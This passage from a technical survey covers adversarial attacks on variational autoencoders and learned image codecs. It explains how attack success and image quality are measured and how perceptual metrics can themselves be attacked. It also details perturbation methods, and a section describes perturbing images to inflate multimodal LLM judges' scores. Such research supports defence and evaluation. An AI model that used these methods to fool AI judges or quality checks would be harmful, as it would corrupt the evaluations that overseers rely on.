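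An untargeted version of the latent attack, which moves enc(x∗) as far as possible from enc(x), usually failed because that distance has no upper limit. The attacker can always lower the loss by altering the image further, until it no longer resembles the original, whereas a targeted attack is finished when the distance to the target latent reaches zero. Limiting the size of the perturbation solves this problem. Khan and Storkey (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry*, use this bounded form, in which the attacker looks for the allowed perturbation that moves the latent furthest.

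### Counting successes with a classifier

An attacker who needs one good picture can look through the results and pick it. To compare attacks over thousands of images, Kos and colleagues needed an automatic test. They decoded the attacked image, encoded the decoded picture again, and gave this second latent to the classifier C:

ŷ = C(enc(dec(enc(x∗)))).

The second pass matters because the classifier attack manipulates the first latent directly, and the classifier's answer there says little about the decoded picture. Kos and colleagues then counted in two ways. With N attacked images, yᵢ the true label of image i and ŷᵢ the answer after the second pass:

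success ignoring the target = (number of images with ŷᵢ ≠ yᵢ) / N

targeted success = (number of images with ŷᵢ = k) / N

They left out images that already belonged to the target class. The success rate ignoring the target can differ widely from the rate that requires it. When the classifier attack tried to turn 7s into 4s, every 7 became some other digit but none became a 4, so the attack scored 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second.

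These are the two success conditions for attacks on classifiers, f(x∗) ≠ f(x) and f(x∗) = k, applied to a classifier's label for the output image. The test gives a clear yes or no, which an image alone does not, but it counts the classifier's errors as successes or failures of the attack. On SVHN, the reconstruction-loss attack on images of a 0 had a success rate ignoring the target of between 29% and 34% for each of the nine target digits. The rate hardly varied with the target, which suggests that many of these images would have been misclassified without any attack. For the latent attack, classifier errors lowered the measured success rate. Its targeted success for the digit 0 was between 48% and 71%, depending on the original digit, although about 85 of 100 such pictures looked like zeros to a person.

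The second encoding can also introduce errors. *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* (Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues, 2020) found that a normally trained VAE does not reliably encode even typical pictures from its own decoder. A decoded image that clearly looks like a zero may therefore get a latent that the classifier labels as something else.

Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, raised two further objections. First, the test checks whether the output belongs to the target's class, not whether it looks like the target. A thick, slanted 0 counts as a success even if the attacker wanted a thin, upright one. In the kitten scenario, a payment request with the wrong account number would belong to the right class but be useless to the attacker. Second, the test requires labelled classes, which faces do not naturally have. Kos and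 colleagues therefore left the classifier out of their CelebA experiments and judged the faces by eye, so they reported no success rates for the one dataset on which the reconstruction-loss attack performed best.

### A steady trade-off

Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, developed a latent attack at about the same time. They used the KL divergence to compare the distributions that the encoder assigns to the altered image and the target, while Kos and colleagues measured the distance between the means. They also tried to attack the output directly, but only blurred it. Kos and colleagues replied that this sounded like their reconstruction-loss attack, which they had found very successful. That was true on MNIST and CelebA, but their result on SVHN, 5 zeros in 100, is closer to what Tabacof and colleagues saw.

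Tabacof and colleagues ran the attack on 25 pairs of original and target pictures, using 100 different weights on the size of the change for each pair. They plotted how far the input had moved from the original against how far the output still was from the target, and did not use a success rate. The curves fell almost in a straight line until the output matched the target as closely as the autoencoder could reproduce it. The researchers had hoped to see a sudden drop, where a small extra change to the input would switch the output to the target. Changes as small as those that mislead a classifier left the reconstruction essentially unchanged.

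A classifier first computes a score for each label and then converts the scores into probabilities. Tabacof and colleagues found that these scores, too, changed in proportion to the change in the input. The sudden switch came from the conversion, which turns a modest shift in the scores into a large shift in probability. An autoencoder has no such last step, so each improvement in the attack requires a proportional change to the input.

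Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues (2018) summarized each of these curves by the area under it, scaled so that a value near 100 means the attack achieved almost nothing. This let them compare latent and output attacks without a classifier. Against two plain VAEs, the two attacks were about equally strong on SVHN. On CelebA the output attack was slightly stronger, with areas of 27 and 24 against 31 and 28 for the latent attack, as Kos and colleagues had also found on faces. The attacks differed most on DRAW, an autoencoder that builds its output in steps and uses attention to choose which part of the image to work on. With 16 steps, its average area was 95 under the latent attack and 47 under the output attack, so a test using only the latent attack would have made DRAW look nearly immune. No attack in the study produced a good copy of the target without visibly distorting the input.

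### Different pictures with the same reconstruction

All these attacks keep the input nearly the same and change the output. In *Adversarial Attack Type I*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2018) proposed the reverse for classifiers, changing a face greatly while the network still recognizes the same person. They took the name from statistics, where a false alarm is a Type I error and a miss is a Type II error, and called the usual kind of attack Type II.

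Sun, Chen and colleagues, in *Type I Attack for Generative Models*, applied the idea to VAEs. Their loss is

‖dec(enc(x∗)) − x‖ − w · ‖x∗ − x‖.

Because of the minus sign, the objective now favors a large change to the input, while the first term keeps the output close to the original picture. One result is an image of noise that the VAE reconstructs as a clean handwritten 1. On MNIST, the altered inputs differed from the originals by 0.611 on average, on a scale where 1 is the full brightness range, while the reconstructions differed by 0.059, less than the VAE's ordinary reconstruction error of 0.099.

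Because the faces had no classes to compare, Sun and colleagues used two face-recognition networks, FaceNet and InsightFace, to check whether the two reconstructions showed the same person. FaceNet treats two faces as the same person if their distance is below 1.2, and the average distance was 0.453. InsightFace requires a similarity above 0.6, and the average was 0.878. Kos and colleagues could also have counted matches on CelebA with an identity check like this.

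Sun and colleagues explain the two types by which features affect a network's output. A Type II attack exploits features that affect the output but should not, and a Type I attack exploits features that should affect it but do not. Some Type I weakness is unavoidable in a compressor, because a latent with fewer values than the image has pixels cannot represent every change. In the kitten scenario, a sender would notice that the picture was noise. The danger is greater where no one looks at the input, as in an automatic archive that would store the noise as a plausible picture.

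### Why variational autoencoders are vulnerable

Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019), in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, traced the weakness to two kinds of sensitivity. A small change in the image can move the latent a long way, and a small change in the latent can completely change the decoded picture. Ordinary training does not do enough to prevent either. For example, if the latent is a single number and the encoder adds almost no randomness, the network could store a kitten at 0.500 and a bank document at 0.501, like entries in a lookup table, and still reconstruct both perfectly. If each image instead occupies a range about 0.1 wide, the decoder cannot distinguish these two, and training has to place similar pictures near each other.

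Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, turned this argument into a formula. They first chose a tolerance r for changes in the output. A VAE withstands a perturbation if its reconstruction is more likely than not to stay within a distance r of the normal one. They then showed that, for small perturbations, a VAE withstands every change up to a size of at least roughly

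σ · Φ⁻¹(p) / ‖J‖.

σ is the smallest spread in the encoder's cloud, ‖J‖ measures how strongly the cloud's centre reacts to changes in the image, and p is the probability that the reconstruction of an unaltered image stays within r. The function Φ⁻¹ converts p into a number of standard deviations, for example 0.84 into about 1. For that p, with σ = 0.1 and ‖J‖ = 2, the safe size is about 0.05. If the encoder were ten times as sensitive, the safe size would be about 0.005.

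Khan and Storkey add that the latent space has empty regions. Accurate reconstruction requires narrow clouds, while the KL term pushes them to fill the prior collectively, and the compromise leaves gaps where the decoder has not learned what to produce. A perturbation can push a latent into a gap. The most efficient perturbation follows the direction in which the encoder amplifies small changes most, which Khan and Storkey compute from the encoder's derivatives.

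Gaps in the latent space explain a ruined output better than one the attacker chose, because a targeted latent attack aims at the latent of a real picture, where the decoder works well. *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC* (2022) offers the hypothesis that, in both cases, the encoder gives the altered image a latent that is improbable for that image under the VAE's own probability model. For example, if an attack gives a picture of a kitten the latent of a bank document, that latent may be ordinary in itself but is very unlikely for the kitten picture.

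A natural remedy is to give the KL term more weight, which widens the clouds. Willetts and colleagues found that this and related penalties made attacks harder but also made the reconstructions worse. They reduced this loss of quality by using several layers of latents. In *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021) found that with a heavier KL term, their attacks moved the latent less, but the decoded pictures still ended up closer to the target than to the original. They also attacked NVAE, a much deeper model that generated some of the best images of any VAE at the time. They measured similarity with an index that compares the structure of two images at several scales and equals 1 for identical images. In one setting, the altered faces scored 0.97 against the originals, but their reconstructions scored 0.65 against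 the target's reconstruction and only 0.25 against the original's.

An attack can also fail because its search was poor. *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues, 2025) points to layers that shrink signals in some directions almost to nothing. If the gradient fades as it passes back through these layers to the pixels, the search stops early and the autoencoder looks more robust than it is. The paper's attack multiplies the error in the final picture by the sum of the changes at all the earlier layers, so that the search can continue using layers with a usable gradient. On five autoencoders, it did more damage than earlier attacks with the same perturbation budget. Some of the resistance that researchers measured in 2016 and 2018 may therefore have come from the optimizers used in the attacks.

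## How to measure an attack when the output is an image or a video

Researchers have scored attacks on autoencoders with classifiers, areas under curves and similarity indices, so the results are hard to compare. Whichever metric they use, they need to measure both how visible the change to the input is and how much the output changed. Otherwise an attack can look strong only because it badly degraded the input.

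*T-MLA* (Kalmykov, Dibo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on learned codecs in which the altered photographs had a PSNR of 50 to 55 decibels and their reconstructions had a PSNR of about 24 to 26 decibels. The typical error was less than 1 brightness level before compression and 13 to 16 levels after it.

### From pixel error to decibels

PSNR is a logarithmic form of the mean squared error. For two images x and y with n values each,

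MSE = (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE).

Higher means closer, and halving the typical error adds about 6 decibels.

A perturbation budget of k/255 sets a lower limit on the input's PSNR. If every value changes by the full k levels, the mean squared error is k² and the PSNR is 20 · log₁₀(255/k). That gives 30.1 decibels at 8/255, 24.0 at 16/255 and 18.0 at 32/255. Most attacks produce a higher PSNR because they change many values by less than k levels.

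Output damage means little unless it is compared with the change to the input. Suppose that an attack with a budget of 32/255 produces reconstructions with a PSNR of 18 decibels, measured against the original photographs. Even a perfect codec that returned its input unchanged could give this result. If the budget was 8/255, the same 18 decibels would mean that the codec had multiplied the typical error by at least four.

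A slight shift of the picture can lower PSNR sharply, a weakness that Larsen and colleagues objected to in pixel errors. PSNR also treats all pixels alike, although pixels on edges and on the main subject matter more to a viewer, as *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out.

### Structure, features and file size

The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares two images one small window at a time. With μ for a window's mean brightness, σ for its standard deviation and σₓᵧ for the covariance of the two windows,

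SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)] · [(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)].

The left factor compares brightness and the right one compares contrast and pattern. The constants, usually 6.5 and 58.5 for ordinary images, keep the fractions stable when a window is dark or flat. The image's score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

Three changes that each shift every pixel by 8 levels have the same PSNR, 30.1 decibels, but different SSIM. Brightening a window evenly from 100 to 108 gives an SSIM of 0.997. Adding a random pattern of +8 and −8 to a flat grey window gives 0.48. Adding the same pattern to a strongly textured window, with a standard deviation of 40, gives 0.98. This agrees with what people see, since faint noise is visible against a clear sky but hidden in foliage.

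MS-SSIM repeats the comparison on smaller and smaller copies of the image, so it also covers coarse structure. Many implementations of both measures compare only brightness and therefore miss false colours. This is a serious gap for codecs, because *Exploring adversarial robustness of JPEG AI* (Kovalev, Bychkov et al., 2024) found that colour errors were often the cause of lower quality in attacked reconstructions.

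LPIPS compares features instead of pixels. It passes both images through a network such as AlexNet, takes the differences between their activations at several layers, and combines them using weights learned from human judgments. A lower value means the images are more similar. *R-LPIPS* (2023) describes the dataset of these judgments, BAPPS, in which people chose which of two distorted images was closer to an original. DISTS also uses a network's features but compares summary statistics over the whole image. It tolerates replacing one patch of grass with another, so it can miss a change where fine detail matters.

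LPIPS and DISTS match human judgments more often than the older measures do. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) selected 12,227 cases from the BAPPS dataset in which all the human raters agreed. LPIPS matched the raters' choice in 92% of these cases and DISTS in 91%, compared with 81% for SSIM and 80% for pixel distance, which ranks images the same way as PSNR.

When the meaning of a picture matters more than its details, researchers use networks that turn a whole image into one list of features. CLIP learned its features by matching pictures with captions, and DINO learned from pictures alone. The similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their feature lists a and b:

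cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

This measure shows whether an attacked output has the same subject as the target, even if the subject has moved. It is poor at detecting small differences, such as a changed account number in a payment request.

VMAF, which Netflix developed for compressed video, uses learned weights to combine several simpler measures into a score that normally runs from 0 to 100. *NIC-RobustBench* (Bychkov, Abud and colleagues, 2026) also uses it for still images, treating each as a one-frame video. VMAF agrees well with viewers' ratings of ordinary compression errors, but its designers did not train it on the blotches and false textures that attacks produce.

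Bits per pixel measures only the size of the compressed file. A 768 × 512 photograph at 0.5 bits per pixel takes 24,576 bytes, however good or bad it looks. Bits per pixel is still worth reporting for attacks on picture quality, because Kovalev and colleagues, like Chen and Ma, found that these attacks also enlarged the files. When the attacked file is larger than the clean one, comparing only the quality of the reconstructions understates the harm.

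### Sets of pictures, and videos

Fréchet inception distance, or FID, is a common score for image generators, and papers on attacks report it too. It passes two sets of images through a classifier called Inception and summarizes the features of each set by their mean μ and covariance Σ:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

FVD does the same for videos, using features from a video network. Neither metric compares an output with its own input. Suppose an attack made a codec return the same 1,000 photographs it was given, but each in place of another. Every output would be wrong, but FID would be zero because the input and output sets would be identical. FID also can't measure an attack on a single photograph, because a set's variation can't be estimated from one image.

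*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) therefore supplements FID with scores for individual images. Two of these, NIQE and BRISQUE, measure how far an image departs from the statistics of natural photographs, without needing the original for comparison. Lower scores are better. Clean images scored 5.64 on NIQE, while images from the paper's own attacks scored between 4.90 and 5.74, so some scored better than the clean ones. These metrics can detect noise, but not whether an image shows the wrong subject.

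A video can have good frames and still flicker, or change a person's face halfway through. VBench, a suite of tests for video generators from 2024, scores 16 aspects separately. One is subject consistency, which uses DINO features. With dₜ for the features of frame t, each frame after the first scores

½ · [cos(d₁, dₜ) + cos(dₜ₋₁, dₜ)],

and the video's score is the average. Suppose that frame 2 has a similarity of 0.9 to frame 1, and that frame 3 has a similarity of 0.7 to frame 1 and 0.9 to frame 2. The two frames score 0.9 and 0.8, and the video scores 0.85. For motion smoothness, VBench removes every other frame, uses another network to guess the missing frames from their neighbours, and checks the guesses against the real frames. Jerky movement is harder to guess.

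A video in which nothing moves does well on both scores, so VBench has a separate score for the amount of motion. Subject consistency also does not measure whether the subject is the right one. If a perturbation made a generator animate a stranger's face instead of the photographer's, the score could stay high as long as that face stayed the same. Comparing the frames with the original photograph would reveal the swap. Researchers can also compare the attacked video with one made from the clean photograph, but they need the same prompt and random seed for both, since a generator makes a different video from each seed.

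### What to compare the output with

Researchers can compare a codec's output with the clean input, the altered input, the clean reconstruction or the attacker's target, and the choice can change which of two attacks looks stronger. Suppose a codec normally decodes a uniform grey patch of brightness 100 as 96. Attack A raises the patch to 108, and the codec returns 114. Attack B lowers it to 92, and the codec returns 82. Attack A's target is 120, and the table gives the distance of both outputs from that target for comparison.

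| Compare the output with | Question | Error, attack A | Error, attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | Does the receiver see the owner's picture? | 14 | 18 |
| Altered input | Did the codec reproduce what it received? | 6 | 10 |
| Clean reconstruction | What did the attack change in the codec's output? | 18 | 14 |
| Target | Did the attacker get the chosen picture? | 6 | 38 |

B looks stronger in the first two rows, and A looks stronger in the third. The codec darkens the patch by 4 levels without any attack, so an attack that brightens the output moves it further from the clean reconstruction than from the clean input.

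Bychkov and colleagues use two scores that combine these comparisons. Write Q for a quality measure such as PSNR or VMAF, x∗ for the altered image and f for the codec:

Δ = Q(x, x∗) − Q(f(x), f(x∗))

δ = Q(x, f(x)) − Q(x∗, f(x∗)).

Δ measures how much further apart the outputs are than the inputs, and is positive when the codec amplifies the perturbation. δ measures how much worse the codec reproduces the altered image than the clean one, and does not account for how visible the perturbation is.

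The two scores usually agree, but not always. Bychkov and colleagues found a rank correlation of up to 0.78 between them. On a codec called ELIC, they compared attacks that pushed the output away from the altered input with attacks that pushed it away from the clean reconstruction. Each kind of attack did better on the score closest to its own objective. With VMAF as the quality measure, pushing away from the altered input gave a Δ of 11.9 and a δ of 2.82. Pushing away from the clean reconstruction gave a higher Δ, 16.5, but a δ of −0.17, so ELIC reproduced the altered images slightly better than the clean ones.

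Readers also have to check the definitions, because Kovalev and colleagues write Δ for the quantity that Bychkov and colleagues call δ. They also need the two PSNR values used to calculate Δ, since a larger Δ doesn't always mean more visible damage. An attack that takes PSNR from 60 decibels at the input to 40 at the output has a Δ of 20, yet few viewers would notice either change. An attack that takes it from 30 to 15 has a Δ of 15 but ruins the picture.

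### The same budget, different visibility

Papers often use ε, the limit on a perturbation's L∞ size, to measure how visible an attack is. But *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that the L∞ size is the same whether one pixel or every pixel changes by 100 levels.

Viewers also notice some attacks more than others at the same ε. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten people each looked at 40 images altered by four attacks, all with ε = 16, and picked the 20 that seemed most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Because everyone had to pick half, these figures rank the attacks but do not measure how often people would notice them in ordinary use. In a separate test that mixed altered and clean images, people identified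 42% of the altered images from one of the two least visible attacks at ε = 16, and 27% at ε = 8.

How easily people notice a perturbation also depends on the image. The 30 participants in *GreedyPixel* (2025) detected perturbations more easily on the tiny images of CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet photographs. Some perturbations within 8/255 change what people think they see. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), most observers took an attacked picture of a house for a road, and one of a sea for a mountain. The classifier chose the same labels as these observers, so it is debatable whether those labels were wrong.

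Other formulas may not do much better than ε. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared people's perception of small changes with pixel norms, SSIM and deep features, and found that none of them matched it. The closest was the pixel 3-norm, which lies between L2 and L∞. However, *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that LPIPS tracked how visible several types of attack were to people. That result concerns averages for each type and strength of attack, so LPIPS may rank attacks correctly without predicting whether a person will notice a particular change.

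### Attacks on the measures themselves

LPIPS, DISTS and many newer quality metrics are neural networks, so they have adversarial examples of their own. To test this, Ghildyal and Liu took the distorted image that the metric rated closer to the original in each of their 12,227 cases, and altered it to make the metric rate the other distorted image closer. PGD could change each pixel value by at most about 4 brightness levels. They also tried a black-box attack that changes a single pixel. The table counts flips only in cases where the metric's ranking matched people's judgment before the attack.

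| Metric | Agreed with people | Flipped by PGD | Flipped by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance (L2) | 80% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 81% | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 92% | 78% | 82% |
| DISTS | 91% | 21% | 67% |

A metric can match human judgments well and still resist PGD, as DISTS does, but a single-pixel attack changed DISTS's ranking in two-thirds of cases. LPIPS was weak against both attacks.

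LPIPS distances can also be too small or too large. *E-LPIPS* (2019) describes images that look very different but have a small LPIPS distance, and slightly altered images that have a large distance from the original. In one test, small changes raised the distance from the original to about three times the average distance between images in the dataset. The paper proposes averaging LPIPS over many randomly transformed copies of the images, which cut the figure to 0.63 times the average distance between images.

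Metrics built on CLIP and DINO features are vulnerable too. *LipSim* (2023) reports that DreamSim, which combines both, lost half its accuracy in predicting human choices under a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.5, and all of it at 2.0.

Training a metric on attacked images makes it only partly resistant to attack. In *BiRQA*, Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2026) measured the rank correlation between metrics and human scores, where 1 is perfect agreement. A strong white-box attack at 8/255 lowered the correlation for LPIPS from 0.893 to 0.239. After their adversarial training, which ranks attacked images against clean ones of known quality, LPIPS reached 0.532 under the same attack and 0.860 on clean images. With the same training, their own metric, BiRQA, reached 0.597 under attack and 0.941 on clean images.

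Some metrics score an image's quality without comparing it to an original. *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics* (Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues, 2023) tested 15 of these against nine attacks that tried to raise the score without improving the picture. The tests used 1,000 still images, 24 videos and more than 11,000 short frame sequences. Perturbations optimized for each image worked better than a fixed pattern added to every image. The researchers rescaled each metric so that clean images scored between 0 and 1. All 15 metrics were vulnerable, but the average gain ranged from 0.10 for MANIQA, the most resistant, to 2.59 for FPR. Attacked images therefore scored far higher on FPR than the best clean image.

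The ranking of the other metrics depended on how the researchers summarized the results. META-IQA ranked first by robustness score, which compares the largest possible change in a metric's value with the actual change, but fifth by average gain.

Antsiferova and colleagues used PSNR, mean squared error and SSIM to check how much the attacks harmed the images. They explain that PSNR is harder to inflate because changing any pixel of a perfect copy lowers it. They also note that some video encoders have a mode optimized to raise VMAF, a learned metric, which can make the picture look worse, and that in a 2021 comparison of codecs the leaders by VMAF were not the ones viewers preferred.

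The risk of overstating the damage from an attack on a codec is greatest when the attacker's objective and the researcher's measure are the same network. An attack that maximizes the LPIPS distance of the output may find changes that LPIPS overrates, so the reported damage would exceed what anyone can see. A second metric reduces the problem but does not remove it. Ghildyal and Liu attacked LPIPS with AlexNet by warping images slightly and then running PGD. The same perturbed images changed which of two images was rated closer to a reference in 43% of cases for LPIPS with VGG and 33% for DISTS, compared with 12% for pixel distance.

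### People and models as judges

Human raters avoid these weaknesses, but a study's design affects its results. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers compared original and altered photographs side by side and said which was altered or that both were the same. The study used 30 pairs at each budget, and at a budget of 4/255 the volunteers did no better than chance. Side-by-side viewing is a strict test because people who see an altered photograph online rarely have the original for comparison. But the "same" option makes chance hard to define, because the rate of correct guesses depends on how often people choose it.

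A small study can miss a difference that exists, so *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) requires positive evidence that an attack is imperceptible. Participants rate how modified images look, and the average rating for the attacked images must lie within 0.2 points of the average for real photographs. Participants must first pass tests of colour vision and comprehension, and inattentive answers are filtered out. With 346 participants, the study tested three attacks that change colours and three that use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps. All six failed to meet the standard for imperceptibility, but none had a limit on pixel changes, so the result does not show that perturbations within a small budget are visible.

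Fazlija and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, a model that accepts images and text, as a cheaper alternative to human raters. It consistently flagged the images from four of the six attacks. A researcher could use such a model to reject a visible attack before paying human raters, but GPT-4o would have missed two attacks that people noticed.

Models can judge the attacker's success as well. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) attacks a model that describes images. A judge model compares the description of the attacked image with a description of the attacker's target and gives a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 or more counts as a success. Scores from two judges, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Terra, were closely correlated (0.937) across 36,000 pairs, but GPT-6.1 Terra scored 0.116 higher on average. A typical pair that Qwen scored 0.45 would therefore fail with Qwen and pass with GPT-6.1 Terra. The tested method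 raised the mean score equally under both judges, but its gain in success rate depended on the judge. Reporting a mean score, or success rates at several thresholds, is therefore safer than reporting a single success rate.

Model judges can also be attacked. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, altered 750 generated images to raise the scores of models that rate how well an image fits its caption. One scoring method uses the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the image shows what the caption describes. With a budget of 8/255, the attack raised the average score from one model from 63.0 to 98.6 out of 100, while random noise barely changed it. Scoring methods that use many small questions or a direct rating were also vulnerable, though some scores moved by less than one point.

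### Choosing a measure for each goal

The table assumes that researchers also report how much the input changed. For the last row, they still disagree about how poor the generated video must be for the photograph to count as protected.

| Attacker's goal | Suitable measure | Compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Spoil a decoded picture | PSNR and MS-SSIM, with human raters for a sample | Clean input and clean reconstruction |
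| Make the decoder output a chosen picture | PSNR or LPIPS for a close copy, CLIP or DINO similarity for the same subject | Target |
| Make the compressed file larger | Bits per pixel | Compressed file of the clean image |
| Mislead a system that uses the picture | That system's error rate | Its error rate on clean reconstructions |
| Stop others from animating a photograph | DINO similarity, motion smoothness and human raters | Clean photograph, and a video made from it with the same prompt and seed |

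## Spoiling the decoded picture: from the first codec attacks to JPEG AI

The simplest attack on a learned codec only tries to make the decoded picture look bad. Earlier attacks on autoencoders for digits and faces had not covered full-resolution photographs. In 2021, Chen and Ma attacked eight codecs using 24 such photographs from the Kodak set, a standard test collection for compression. All eight returned visibly damaged pictures.

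### One attack, step by step

The attacker first runs the clean photograph x through the codec and keeps the reconstruction f(x). They then add faint random noise to x and adjust it over 1,000 steps. Chen and Ma call their method the fast threshold-constrained distortion attack, or FTDA. Each step lowers a loss with two cases:

loss = D(x, x∗), if D(x, x∗) ≥ ε

loss = 1 − D(f(x), f(x∗)), if D(x, x∗) < ε.

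D is the mean squared difference between two images, with brightness running from 0 to 1, and ε is 0.0001. If the perturbation is stronger than ε, the step weakens it. Otherwise, the step increases the difference between the two reconstructions. The initial noise matters because without it x∗ would equal x, so f(x∗) would equal f(x) and the gradient of their squared difference would be zero.

At each step, the attacker encodes and decodes the altered image, computes the loss, and backpropagates it through the decoder, the latent and the encoder to the pixels. Rounding the latent blocks the gradient, as it does in training.

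The toy codec from the opening section shows how an attacker can get past this. It encodes the pixels 52, 54, 90 and 92 as (7.2, 1.9), rounds that to (7, 2) and decodes this to 50, 50, 90 and 90. Suppose the attacker may change each pixel by up to 4 levels and starts by raising the first and third by 1. The first latent value becomes 7.25, which still rounds to 7. The decoded picture stays the same, so the attacker can't tell from it which way to change the pixels.

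If the attacker leaves out the rounding during the search, the decoded values rise from 53 and 91 to 53.5 and 91.5, and the gradient shows that brightening any of the four pixels would raise them further. Two steps of 2 levels each, with clipping, take every pixel to its limit. This is the 4-level change that makes all four decoded pixels jump by 10 levels when the rounding is restored.

An attacker can also stay closer to the real codec during the search by replacing rounding with random noise, as codec designers do in training. Another option is to round normally when computing the picture but calculate the gradient as if rounding had not changed the value. Chen and Ma do not specify which substitute they used.

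PGD achieves the same result in fewer steps. Kurihara and Sun's 2025 paper *Efficient Adversarial Attack and Training on Learned Image Compression* used 40 steps of about 2.6 brightness levels each, with a budget of about 7.7 levels. The altered photographs looked almost the same as the originals, but one codec decoded them with patches of black-and-white noise and another with large coloured blotches.

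Chen and Ma found that PGD and two similar methods were faster than FTDA but weaker. Carlini and Wagner's attack was slightly stronger than FTDA but took far longer.

### Every codec, at every quality setting

Chen and Ma measured damage with ΔPSNR, which shows how much a codec amplifies the perturbation. At 10 decibels, the codec has multiplied the typical error by about 3.2, and at 20 decibels, by 10. The table gives averages over six quality settings. Researchers train codecs to limit either pixel error or loss of structure measured by MS-SSIM, and Chen and Ma tested both kinds where they could.

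| Codec | Distinctive feature | ΔPSNR, trained on pixel error | ΔPSNR, trained on MS-SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballé 2016 | Simplest entropy model | 14.0 | 20.6 |
| Ballé 2018 | Second latent (hyperprior) | 11.4 | 16.5 |
| Minnen 2018 | Also predicts from neighbouring latent values | 10.4 | 15.0 |
| Cheng 2020 | Attention layers | 18.3 | 14.0 |
| NLAIC | Non-local attention | 10.2 | 15.0 |
| Weixin 2021 | NLAIC in fixed-point arithmetic | 11.5 | not tested |
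| InvCompress | Invertible network | 13.0 | not tested |

The eighth codec, HiFiC, is trained partly against a discriminator to make its pictures look realistic, and its ΔPSNR was 13.5. InvCompress was no safer than the other codecs, even though its core network can be run backwards exactly and it loses information only in rounding and in some extra layers around the core.

When damage is measured by PSNR, codecs trained on MS-SSIM look more vulnerable in four of the five pairs. PSNR is based on pixel error, which these codecs were not trained to limit. When Chen and Ma attacked the MS-SSIM of Ballé 2018's output instead, the version trained on pixel error lost more, so each version was weaker on the measure it was not trained on.

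Random noise of the same strength had almost the opposite effect, since the codecs tended to suppress it. Chen and Ma recorded how strongly 10,000 training images activated each channel of one codec's latent. An adversarial image pushed some channels far outside this range, especially channels that ordinary photographs hardly use. The decoder was rarely trained on such values, which helps explain why adversarial noise affects it differently from random noise.

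The attacked pictures got worse at higher quality settings, which use higher bitrates. Chen and Ma suggest that a codec at a low bitrate discards much of the perturbation along with fine detail. Kurihara and Sun saw the same trend in two codecs, where attacks reduced PSNR by a larger percentage at higher quality. At the highest setting, an attack raised one codec's loss, R + λD, from 3.1 to 36.7. Their losses at different settings are hard to compare, though, because λ, which weights pixel error, is about fifty times larger at the highest quality than at the lowest one they tested.

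### Making the perturbation harder to see

Chen and Ma's perturbations were faint but covered the whole picture, including smooth areas where people notice noise most easily. In *Reconstruction Distortion of Learned Image Compression with Imperceptible Perturbations*, Sui, Li and colleagues added a frequency-based constraint. People are less sensitive to changes in high frequencies, which are the fine, rapidly changing detail in an image. Sui and colleagues report that the decoded pictures were so noisy that objects were practically unrecognizable.

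Attacks that use only high frequencies are at a disadvantage because codecs discard fine detail first. Bychkov and colleagues tested one such attack, SSAH. On the highest-quality version of JPEG AI that they tried, it had a ΔSSIM of −0.087, meaning the codec weakened the perturbation. The strongest attack on that version could use all frequencies and reached 0.383. SSAH did work on CDC, which decodes with a diffusion model, with a ΔSSIM of up to 0.148.

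Attackers can also treat brightness and colour separately. Kovalev and colleagues included an attack called cAdv that shifts an image's colours with a filter instead of adding noise. They also tried losses that count only errors in brightness, and found JPEG AI vulnerable to them. Attacks using these losses aim to damage only brightness, though their perturbations may still change colours. In Bychkov and colleagues' tests, one brightness-only loss did the most harm as measured by SSIM, but it was weaker than its full-colour version on all 13 codec designs as measured by ΔVMAF. SSIM often ignores colour, so it may favour attacks on brightness.

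#### T-MLA

Kalmykov and colleagues designed T-MLA to hide its perturbation in an image's existing texture. It splits the image with a wavelet transform, which separates the averages of neighbouring pixels from their differences. Two pixels of 100 and 104, for example, have an average of 102 and a difference of 4. The differences describe the finest detail, and repeating the step on the averages gives coarser detail. T-MLA uses three rounds and changes the resulting numbers, called coefficients, at every scale.

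Adding noise to the coefficients would achieve nothing new, because the transform is linear and the result would equal some pattern of noise added to the pixels. Kalmykov and colleagues therefore use a non-linear formula. For a coefficient w and a noise value n, the new coefficient is

w∗ = sign(w) · log(exp(|w|) + n).

When n is small, this is close to

w + sign(w) · n · exp(−|w|),

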